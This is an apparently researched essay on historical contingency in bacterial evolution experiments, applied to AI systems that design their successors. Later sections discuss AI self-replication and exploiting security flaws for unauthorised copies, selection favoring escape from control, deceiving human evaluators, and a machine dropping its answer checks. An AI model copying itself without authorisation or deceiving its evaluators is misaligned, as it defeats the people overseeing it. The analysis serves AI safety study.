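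Batarseh and colleagues began with ten strains that had already adapted to 42.2 °C, half through mutations in the gene *rpoB* and half through mutations in *rho*. They then evolved six populations from each strain at 19 °C for 1,000 generations. The populations' fitness afterwards depended on which founder they came from, and strains with different histories had adapted through mutations in different sets of genes. Less fit founders tended to improve more among the *rpoB* strains, as diminishing returns would predict, but less among the *rho* strains.

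Seven populations in that experiment died out, including four of the six descended from one *rpoB* founder and two of the six descended from another. The fitness comparisons could include only the survivors, so they left out some of the lineages that suffered most and can make a bad starting point look less harmful than it was.

### The population that learned to eat citrate

The flasks in Lenski's experiment contain about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, largely by accident. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the excess to a medium designed in 1950, whose makers added extra citrate because it helped penicillin kill bacteria. Other laboratories adopted the recipe for other purposes and kept the citrate. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, so the bacteria left it unused for thousands of generations.

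After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population, called Ara−3, began to eat citrate. An accidental duplication had placed a second copy of a transporter gene, *citT*, next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. The first cells with this duplication used only a little of the citrate, because the transporter has to export a molecule such as succinate for every citrate it brings in. A later mutation activated another transporter that recovers the exported molecules. By 33,000 generations, cells with both changes dominated the population, which had grown several times larger.

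This might have happened only once because the duplication was extremely rare but possible at any time, or because the trait needed earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Restarting evolution from frozen ancestors could distinguish the two explanations, because only the second predicts that later ancestors should evolve the trait more readily than earlier ones.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted the population from clones frozen at 16 points in its history. In three experiments, citrate use evolved again in 4 of 72 replays, 5 of 340 and 8 of 2,800. Every success came from a clone frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The earlier mutations had made the trait possible in these experiments, but still unlikely.

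*Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) divides the innovation into three phases: earlier mutations made it possible, the duplication produced it, and later mutations refined it. One of the enabling mutations altered citrate synthase, a central metabolic enzyme. The mutation improved growth on acetate, which the bacteria excrete when they feed on glucose, and also happened to prepare them to use citrate.

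Leon and colleagues then found that preparation for citrate use did not build up steadily. They inserted an active copy of the transporter gene into the original ancestor and into 23 strains from later in the population's history, then raced each altered strain against an otherwise matching one without it. The gene seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest effect the method can detect. It harmed 11 of the 23 later strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. In the strain where citrate use actually arose, it raised fitness by only a little over 2%.

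So the ancestor may already have been able to benefit from the first step. But early in the experiment, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were spreading through the population, and they would have driven out a rare mutant with a 1% advantage before it could improve. Some of these mutations then made the first step harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to become strong ones only after further mutations had restored the first step's benefit and large gains on glucose had become scarce. Intense selection for the best immediate improvement had kept the population from using a much larger food supply for many thousands of generations.

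*80,000 Generations*, from the Barrick Lab, which now runs the experiment, reports that Ara−3 is still the only one of the twelve populations to have evolved the trait.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that any of this demonstrates contingency. In a different strain, K-12, they obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. When they kept glucose in the medium but moved the cultures weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared in one or two weeks. K-12 has a working control system for the transporter that recovers succinate, while Lenski's strain has a broken one and needed an extra mutation to compensate. They argue that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all twelve populations would probably have become citrate users quickly. They also estimate the combined chance of the two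 key mutations at about one in 10¹⁴. At that rate, roughly one cell with both would be expected among all those the experiment had produced by then, so luck alone might explain the single success.

Minnich and Hovde's results show that citrate use is not inherently difficult for *E. coli*. But luck alone doesn't easily explain why the restarts succeeded only from later ancestors. If the choice of strain decides whether a trait takes two weeks or fifteen years to evolve, the outcome depends heavily on where the population began, which is part of its history. Minnich and Hovde have moved the decisive event back to the choice of strain in 1988, and shown that a different transfer schedule could have made that choice matter much less.

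### When different populations take the same road

Citrate use is famous partly because it is unusual. Some experiments repeat themselves to a remarkable degree, even at the level of genes.

In July 2015, a group at the Technion in Israel put *E. coli* into five flasks of rich medium and gave them no more food. The survivors have lived ever since on the remains of dead cells. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. In lineages without unusually high mutation rates, 88.5% of the mutations fell in sites that had mutated in at least two of the five populations, although those sites make up only 5.7% of the genome. More than 90% of all clones had a mutation in the genes for the core of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. One of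 these mutations appeared early in all five flasks and had dropped below detection in all of them by day 127.

Yet about a third of the repeatedly mutated sites also showed signs of dependence on history. Mutations at one site tended to occur in the same lineages as mutations at another, and for most of the clearest pairs, the same one always came first. Zion and colleagues inferred the dependence from these patterns and didn't test it by inserting the mutations in different orders. Only about a fifth of the pairs involve genes with a known functional connection. If they are right, the later mutation depends on the earlier one, but the earlier one occurs so reliably that the whole sequence is still fairly predictable.

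In other cases, populations reach the same fitness by routes that exclude each other. Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, studied 24 populations that had evolved for 8,000 generations in environments containing lactose. A mutation that disables the gene *lacI* arises often and leaves the cell's machinery for digesting lactose permanently switched on. It had become common in 16 of the populations but was undetectable in the other eight.

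Bad luck is unlikely to explain why eight populations lacked the mutation that disables *lacI*. In simulations of populations far smaller than the real ones, the mutation took over more than 90% of the time. Karkare and colleagues therefore inserted it into strains from those eight populations, where it was either neutral or harmful and reduced fitness by an average of 7%. These populations had evolved another way to start growing sooner after each transfer to fresh medium. Their delay had fallen from 5 hours in the ancestor to 2.96 hours, the same as the average in strains with the *lacI* mutation. In one population, the benefit of disabling *lacI* fell from 8.3% to slightly below zero within the first 500 generations. The main suspected cause is a mutation near a different gene, *uspB*.

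A population's history determined whether a common, beneficial mutation would remain beneficial. Fitness measurements alone would not have shown this, because the two groups of populations ended up equally fit.

### Early gains that limit later ones

An early improvement can also leave a population worse off in the long run. In a study that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers restarted evolution from four early clones of another of Lenski's populations. Two rival lineages had existed at the time, and the one that eventually won had been less fit, so keeping only the fittest clone would have discarded it. The replays showed that the winning lineage was more likely to improve further. An interaction between mutations at two sites made it more likely to produce large beneficial mutations later.

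*Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with *E. coli*. In a culture tube, the bacteria often split into two types, one that forms a film at the surface, where there is more oxygen, and one that lives in the liquid below. The film depends on hair-like structures called fimbriae, which take a lot of resources to make. Patton and colleagues deleted a gene needed for the main kind of fimbriae and compared the altered strain with the normal one, in tubes and in well-mixed flasks. Six populations for each combination of strain and container evolved for 91 days, or about 215 generations.

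At first, the deletion was an advantage in both settings, because the normal strain used resources to make fimbriae that were of little benefit. Both strains then improved a great deal in the flasks, but only the normal strain did in the tubes. The altered strain's fitness there rose to just 1.04 times its ancestor's, compared with 1.29 to 1.40 times in the other three groups, and the normal strain overtook it. *E. coli* has genes for other kinds of fimbriae that it doesn't normally use, but none of the altered populations regained the ability to form a film.

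Patton and colleagues suggest that these populations are stuck near a local peak. That is reasonable, although 215 generations is far fewer than the 31,500 that citrate use took to evolve, and the populations may just need longer to escape. They also made the deletion themselves, so the experiment shows how such a mutation affects later evolution but not how often it would arise and spread naturally. Their most useful finding may come from comparing tubes with flasks, which showed that the same early mutation prevented later improvement only where there was a second niche to occupy.

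How a population evolves can even depend on the history of another species. In one experiment, phage lambda evolved the ability to enter *E. coli* through a new surface protein in 24 of 96 populations. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* describes replays in which the phage instead faced bacteria that had already evolved resistance. None of the twelve populations gained the new ability. If the chance were still one in four, all twelve would fail only about 3% of the time.

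### How a change becomes hard to undo

In all these cases, an earlier change affects which later ones are useful. Entrenchment is the reverse effect, in which later changes come to depend on an earlier one, so undoing it becomes more harmful. The best evidence comes from ancient proteins. By comparing the versions of a protein in living species, researchers can infer the version a distant ancestor had, make it in the laboratory, and add or remove historical mutations one at a time.

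A well-studied example is the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the hormone cortisol. Its ancestor also responded to other hormones. Li and colleagues recount that one of the mutations that made the receptor specific to cortisol was tolerable only after another, "permissive" mutation had occurred.

*An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton, 2009) tested whether the receptor's evolution could be reversed. The researchers took the later, cortisol-specific receptor and reversed the mutations that had switched its function, but the resulting protein didn't work at all. Five further mutations had accumulated after the switch. They improved the new function but destabilised parts of the structure that the old form had needed. When the researchers reversed those five as well, the ancestral function could return.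 However, reversing the five first did not improve the ancestral function, so natural selection for that function would not have favoured those reversals.

The switch had therefore become much harder to reverse than when it happened, even though nobody had selected for permanence. This claim covers only one route back, and the experiment did not rule out that the receptor could regain its old range of hormones through different mutations.

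A mutation can matter at one point without becoming entrenched. A citrate synthase mutation helped Ara−3 use citrate but later became a handicap. New mutations in the same gene then pushed the enzyme's activity below its original level, and the population could still use citrate. A mutation that persists isn't necessarily entrenched either, since one that makes no difference can survive simply because nothing removes it. To show that a change is entrenched, researchers have to undo it and measure the damage.

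### Replays with evolving programs

Digital organisms make some of these tests easier. They are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate when the copying goes wrong, and compete for processing time. Researchers control every condition and can reconstruct a population's history perfectly, which no one can do for bacteria.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, gave self-replicating computer programs extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, which compares two numbers digit by digit and reports where they match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only this operation, it evolved in none of 50.

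The programs that first performed the operation differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they relied on many earlier mutations inherited from their ancestors. The populations took different routes, and no particular intermediate step was essential. Some mutations were harmful when they first occurred, so a search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed the routes that included them.

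The reward scheme thus determined whether any populations succeeded, and which ones did depended on chance and history. These programs offer only a limited comparison with self-improving AI, because they change through random copying errors and cannot predict which changes will help.

### From fitness to genes, and from close relatives to distant ones

In the experiments they surveyed, Blount and colleagues found that replicate populations tend to resemble each other most in fitness, less in their other traits, and least in their genes. Populations often have mutations in the same genes but rarely share the same mutation.

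Bedhomme and colleagues evolved 60 lineages of a plant virus under six different histories, some in a single host species and others alternating between two, and then moved them all to tobacco. After 15 rounds of infection there, earlier differences in how well the viruses infected plants and how much damage they did had largely disappeared, except for infectivity in one of the four host species. But 68 of the 94 mutations from the first phase were still present, and only 9% of the new ones occurred in more than one lineage. This virus has many pairs of incompatible mutations, which can create separate peaks in its fitness landscape. As Bedhomme and colleagues had expected, history strongly affected the virus's genes, yet the viruses were not trapped in poor adaptations to tobacco.

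History tends to affect fitness least, traits more and genes most, but there are exceptions. In the experiment by Plucain and colleagues, history affected how fit the bacteria became but not which genes mutated in the second phase. That comparison included only 31 new mutations, however, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

The second pattern is that outcomes differ more when the founders are less closely related. Parallel replays, which start from one ancestor, tend to give more similar results than experiments with different founders. When founders differ, populations seem to converge less under selection the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed. Smith, Smith and colleagues report in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both ancient and recent history affect fitness, but only recent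 history does so predictably.

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie and colleagues (2021) directly measured the effect of evolutionary distance between starting points. They reconstructed ancestors from different points in the history of one protein family and put them all under the same strong selection to bind particular partners. Proteins that started from distantly related ancestors acquired virtually no mutations in common, because the substitutions that had built up over time had changed which mutations would work.

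In nature, close relatives also evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, but Blount and colleagues treat this evidence cautiously. Biologists notice a shared adaptation after it has appeared, and they rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions without evolving it. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora and once each in two other groups of mammals, but nobody has counted the predators that might have benefited from them and never evolved them.

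## What changes when AI systems design their own successors?

AI systems that write their successors' code or choose their successors' training have more freedom than bacteria, which can't choose their mutations. A mutation arises whether or not it helps, usually changes little, and carries almost nothing that the cell has learned. The AI systems' greater freedom makes their lineages less dependent on history in some ways and more dependent in others.

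### How design differs from mutation

An AI agent can direct changes to its successor by reading its own code, finding what slows it down and proposing a repair. Its lineage therefore depends less on history, because it need not wait for a rare accident as the citrate-eating bacteria did. But the agent's own code and training determine what it proposes, so two AI lineages with different founders may never try the same changes. Most bacterial populations, by contrast, undergo a similar range of mutations whatever their past. A designer that proposes only immediate gains will also miss routes that pass through harmful changes, as some of the digital organisms' routes did.

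Designed changes can also be large, which helps a lineage escape local optima like the one that trapped the example program. Large steps also make each decision matter more, since one redesign can change a lineage as much as thousands of mutations would. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adds that mutations are roughly reversible, while a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent. Developers can return to the old version if they keep it, but deleting it may commit every later system to the redesign.

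AI systems can pass on what they learn, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out. A successor can start with its parent's notes, data or fine-tuned weights. Lineages that learn from the same environment should therefore grow more alike in whatever that environment rewards, even if they started out very different. But inherited learning also preserves effects of a lineage's history, because a successor can receive habits that no test rewarded or punished.

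Finally, lineages can borrow from one another. Developers can merge the weights of two models, or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from other species. Borrowing weakens dependence on history because a lineage can acquire a part it would have been unlikely to evolve. For example, if Lenski's *E. coli* could have copied the K-12 strain's working control system for the succinate transporter, they would have needed one fewer mutation to live well on citrate.

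A borrowed component still has to work with the rest of the system. For example, a binary parser is useless to a program that stores text. If many lineages borrow the same component, they become more alike, and an accident in that component's history affects all of them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Who decides which designs survive matters as much as who proposes them. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criterion and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment in which systems copy themselves, and human control erodes.

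Breeders can make lineages with different histories more alike through their choice of selection criterion. An ecosystem might also make lineages more alike, but in ways that nobody chose. Müller and colleagues argue from biology and from decades of experiments with digital organisms that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. If they are right, lineages might converge on these harmful behaviors largely regardless of their founders' good intentions.

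When AI developers breed systems, they select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or evade them. Farmers, by contrast, mostly selected animals for traits such as yield, which did not help the animals escape, and domesticated animals became easier to control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, researchers also warn that when control over reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favors traits that escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

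The philosopher Maarten Boudry shares the team's interest in evolution as a guide to AI risk, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he agrees that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. But he thinks the team overstates how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders must judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports their point about tests, since 10,000 independent test tasks have only about a 1% chance of revealing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

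Müller and colleagues have weaker evidence that an ecosystem is near. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Copying is necessary for an ecosystem, but the copies must also vary, pass on their differences, and survive or fail for reasons that people don't control. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying they cite did not result from evolution, and they rest part of their case on the precautionary principle.

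The boundary between the scenarios may be hard to see. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking an agent and its surrounding software for five things: the ability to start new copies, persistent features that later copies inherit, ways of varying, selection pressures, and access to outside resources such as cloud computing. The selection pressures they list include user engagement and market performance, so a company can control every copy of its model and still let its customers' preferences shape the lineage.

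### A machine that must prove each improvement

Design could in principle remove chance from selection altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

1. The initial software contains a problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u that defines success.
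2. The proof searcher systematically tries out short programs that generate proofs. Each can also propose a rewrite of the machine's software.
3. For each proposed rewrite, it seeks a proof that u(switch now) > u(keep the present software running).
4. If it finds such a proof in time, the machine makes the switch. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The utility function is typically the total reward that the machine expects over the rest of its life. If r(t) is the reward at time t and the machine's life ends at time T, then

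u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

A hill climber compares a rewrite with the software's current performance, whereas a Gödel machine compares it with everything the current software would do in the future if kept, including adopting any better rewrite its proof searcher would later find.

Suppose a machine will run for 1,000 steps and earns 1 point per step. After 100 steps, it evaluates rewrite A, which would earn 3 points per step but erase the proof searcher. Switching is worth 900 × 3 = 2,700 points. If the machine keeps searching, it will find rewrite B after another 300 steps and earn 5 points per step from then on, so waiting is worth 300 × 1 + 600 × 5 = 3,300 points. If the machine's axioms are consistent and describe the situation correctly, it cannot prove that A is better than waiting, because that is false. A hill climber would switch to A because it immediately earns more per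 step, and would then be unable to find B.

If A instead left the searcher in place, the machine could use A for 300 steps and then switch to B. That would be worth 3,900 points, so taking A would be the right choice. This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem: whenever the machine rewrites itself, the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce later. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine has no local maxima.

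"Global" here covers only what this particular searcher would find with the time and memory it has. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore real improvements. Two machines with the same utility function but different axioms or search orders could end up with different software. A machine might also find no proof at all and keep its poor initial software forever. Schmidhuber argues that humans couldn't do much in such a case either, but engineers routinely adopt improvements based on tests rather than proofs, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

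The theorem also takes the goal as given. If the utility function u counts answers per second, whether or not they are correct, the machine could correctly prove that it should stop checking its answers. A rewrite that restored the checks would lower u, so the machine could never prove that the rewrite was useful. Any rewrite of the utility function would have to pass the same test under the current function.

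Schmidhuber notes that when a self-rewriting machine proves that a rewrite is worthwhile, the proof also covers the later rewrites that follow from it. Each successor therefore inherits the original goal along with a proof that, judged by that goal, the expected consequences of switching, including all the later changes, are better than those of waiting. In this idealised case, the initial choice of goal matters about as much as it could. People who control the rewards can still influence what the machine does, but they can't change its aim of maximising reward.

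### A tree of possible programs

Harris replaces the single machine and its proofs with a population of programs that design successors of varying quality. The possible programs form an endless tree. The first program is the root, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. A program's code fixes the probability Q that it will propose a given successor. People control its fitness f, the computing resources they give to its descendants, so this is a breeder scenario. The amount of each program in the next generation is

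amount of successor = Q × f(parent) × amount of parent.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and every successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls because there are no alternatives to select from.

Even in biology, a type's own fitness does not determine its long-run success, because its offspring may differ from it. In Harris's model of random mutation with two dimensions of variation, a fitness peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports long-run growth of about 0.76 per generation, because so many offspring fall outside it. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide supports about 0.90, so the population on it eventually outgrows the other.

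For self-designing programs, the corresponding measure is the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program n and let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is the limit of

Z(s)^(1/s)

as s grows, when that limit exists. It is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. If a lineage's mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4, for example, its exponent is 2, because it quadruples every two generations.

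A program's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the program's descendants are also the ancestor's. Suppose program n produces only a thousandth of a unit of program m, but m's lineage triples every generation. After t more generations, n has at least 0.001 × 3^t units of descendants. Counting the small start, average growth is at least a factor of 2.80 per generation over 100 generations and 2.98 over 1,000. The effect of the small start vanishes in the limit, so n's exponent is at least 3. The exponent measures a program's potential, which some branches of its lineage preserve and others lose.

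Harris gives an example in which each program has two possible successors, equally likely. The first program has fitness 1. Step 1 raises fitness and step 0 lowers it, by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. In this tree, the lineage exponent equals the ceiling that the fitness of a program's descendants can approach:

| Steps taken so far | Fitness | Ceiling for descendants |
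|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A first step of 0 lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1. Every later step can go up, but together those steps add less than 1/2, so the lineage never regains the fitness of the first program. A wrong step in the second generation lowers the ceiling by only 0.5, and one in the tenth lowers it by about 0.002. Early choices matter most here because Harris halved the step size each generation. The example doesn't show whether steps in real AI lineages shrink this way, which remains an open question.

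How much a bad first step matters also depends on how many branches developers keep. If they keep them all and allocate resources by fitness, programs that began with 0 make up 50% of the first generation, 25% of the second, 10% of the third and about 4% of the fourth. Eventually, nearly all the resources go to programs close to fitness 2. If developers instead keep one randomly chosen successor in each generation, the lineage's final fitness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the first step decides which half of that range it falls in.

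Testing both successors and keeping the better one also leads towards 2, because in this tree the fitter successor always has the higher ceiling. That strategy fails when a lineage has to get worse before it gets better. Suppose the first program has two equally likely successors. One has fitness 1.2, as do all its descendants. The other has fitness 0.8, as does its only successor, but all later descendants have fitness 1.6. Developers who keep only the better successor stay at 1.2 forever. If they keep both branches, the second shrinks to 31% of the population by the third generation, then overtakes the first in the sixth.

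Keeping every branch works so well partly because the model lets a lineage become arbitrarily small without dying out. A lineage that shrinks to a billionth of the population can still recover. Real developers have limited computing resources and would probably stop running it long before it got that small. They could store a copy cheaply, but would need a reason to start it again.

### When does fitness reach its maximum?

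Harris proves that mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two conditions. Reachable fitness must have an upper limit, and at least a fixed share η of every program's successors must be "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the program and produce only copies of themselves.

To see why, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. Once any locked copies with fitness above 1.9 exist, this group multiplies more than 1.9-fold in each generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less can't keep up. Unlocked programs with higher fitness lose a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so the rest multiply at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8-fold. The locked group therefore takes over. The same argument works for any threshold just below 2, such as 1.99.

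A weaker condition, that each program has at least a 10% chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, guarantees only that long-run growth won't fall below 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population even with locking.

"Reachable" means reachable from the first program. If one laboratory starts with the program that took step 1 in Harris's tree, another starts with the program that took step 0, and both add locked copies, the theorem applies to each. The first laboratory's programs converge to 2 and the second's to 1. The theorem rules out a lineage getting stuck below the best design it could have reached, but lineages with different founders can still converge to different values. If the two laboratories' programs competed for the same resources, the better lineage would take over.

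People's decisions also affect which designs a lineage can reach. A program that gets no resources leaves no descendants, so refusing to run it rules out any design that the lineage could reach only through that program.

Programs can also converge in fitness without converging in their goals. Suppose two locked programs both have fitness 2 but pursue different goals, and one has twice as many copies as the other when all remaining programs become negligible. Both double every generation, so the ratio stays at two to one forever. Selection favors neither goal because the two programs are equally fit, so an accident of timing can determine which goal most of the population has. Almost every program is by then a locked copy, so no later redesign will change this.

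Harris gives a separate result on deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving its human evaluators, and that the two traits evolve independently. Under the same conditions as before, both contributions converge to their reachable maxima, no matter how much more capability contributes than deception. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the population's fitness approaches 12, which requires maximising both.

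Harris therefore suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the pressure to deceive people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Many of the qualities people want in an AI system are also hard to test objectively. The result assumes that the two contributions add together and that the traits vary independently. If deceiving people made programs less capable, or if evaluators cut off every program they caught, the best reachable combination might include little deception.

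In the model, programs don't communicate or interact strategically, and none changes its design strategy in response to other programs or to human behaviour. Lineages also can't borrow from each other, merge their code or arrive at the same program by different routes, because separate branches of a tree never rejoin. Their designs therefore stay distinct by assumption, though their fitness can converge.

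### Faster search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, allow systems to inherit what they learn and to search for improvements. Individuals in their model choose between two actions, and in each generation only those who chose the successful action reproduce. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time the other action succeeded. For a lineage in which a share f choose the first action, the loss of growth per generation is

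R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In their main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still behave in the old way. Lo and Zhao compare how long three processes take to cut the population's loss to 1% of its initial value:

| Process | How the maladapted lineage changes | Average number of generations |
|---|---|---|
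| Darwinian | It doesn't; the adapted lineage replaces it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns, closing 10% of the gap per generation, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | It also tries a random improvement that closes up to half the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | It tries ten such improvements and keeps the best | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation takes longer the rarer adapted individuals are at the start, and it never happens if there are none, because the model has no mutation. Learning and search remove this dependence on the starting population, because the maladapted lineage can improve itself. But weak learning can be slower than selection alone. When learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, adaptation takes 223 generations, partly because the maladapted lineage keeps improving enough to slow its replacement.

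Lo and Zhao then give the learning lineage a faulty evaluator, which guides it towards the wrong behaviour. The lineage approaches that behaviour exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only speeds this up. The evaluator records steady progress, but some of the true loss never goes away.

The population as a whole can still recover, because selection in this model depends on real success. The lineage with the correct behaviour eventually outgrows the other, but it may take a long time. The following estimates use Lo and Zhao's formulas, with a correct behaviour of 0.6 and a correct lineage that starts as one individual in 10,000:

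| Evaluator's target | True loss per generation at that target | Generations until the correct lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.192 | About 50 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | About 460 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | About 1,800 |

Selection takes longest to correct the smallest errors. With a target of 0.55 and one variant per generation, the lineage's loss as measured by the evaluator falls about 80 times as fast as selection reduces the population's true loss. Small errors also do less harm in the model, and aiming for 0.55 still removes about 94% of the original loss. This is less reassuring for the values of AI systems, because an aim can matter a great deal to people while hardly affecting how well a system competes.

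The correction also requires a lineage that behaves correctly from the start and never learns from the faulty evaluator, because otherwise there is nothing to replace the faulty systems with. If developers use the same faulty test to decide which lineages receive computing resources, selection will reinforce the error. Lo and Zhao therefore call for independent evaluation and for people to keep the power to reject changes and stop the process.

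Their model leaves out much of what makes history matter elsewhere. Behaviour varies along a single line with one best point, so a search can't get stuck at a local optimum, and every variant moves towards the evaluator's target by assumption. The learning rate, the reach of each variant, the number of variants and the evaluator stay the same in every generation. The systems therefore improve their behaviour without getting better at improving it, and they can't repair or corrupt the evaluator.

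## Do today's self-improving agents get stuck?

Programs can differ from one another in countless ways, unlike the behaviour in Lo and Zhao's model, so a search among them could get stuck. Several research groups have built AI agents that search this way by rewriting their own code. Most of these agents write software. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working routine. The agents rewrite only the scaffold, and the model stays the same.

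### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests on coding tasks. Because a search guided by tests can stop at a local optimum, they also gave their system an archive of earlier agents to branch from. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
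2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt a further 140.
5. A child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

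If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, the second solves 40% and has one child, and the third solves 20% and has none. Their selection weights are 0.100, 0.134 and 0.047, so the system picks the second agent about 48% of the time and the third about 17%. A hill climber would always pick the first.

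The main run lasted 80 iterations and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had given themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system, and repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

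| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it always built on its newest working agent, even when that agent was worse than the one before, so it wasn't hill climbing. Its failure shows the harm of being unable to undo a bad change. The version that always edits the best agent is a better test for local optima. It finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench, which is consistent with getting stuck at a local optimum, but on Polyglot the gap was only four tasks out of 50.

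When the starting agent made every edit, the search could not benefit from better editors. Only about a third of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with about half in the full system.

Two agents on the path to the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, yet their descendants went on to beat every earlier agent. A search that rejected every child scoring below its parent would have cut off this path. But both drops may have been due to chance. When an agent's true success rate is 40%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so a child can easily score below its parent without being worse. To show that the search crossed a valley in performance, researchers would have to retest those two agents on many more tasks and check that the later gains depended on the changes made at those iterations.

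The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system three times on Polyglot, and the best scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, or about one of the 50 tasks. The three runs gave similar results, but the scores are probably too high. The agent that scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents, and the search may also have adapted to those particular tasks.

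### Judging an agent by its descendants

Choosing parents by their scores assumes that high-scoring agents produce good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) found that this assumption often fails, so an agent can score well and still be a poor starting point for further improvement. The paper's system therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

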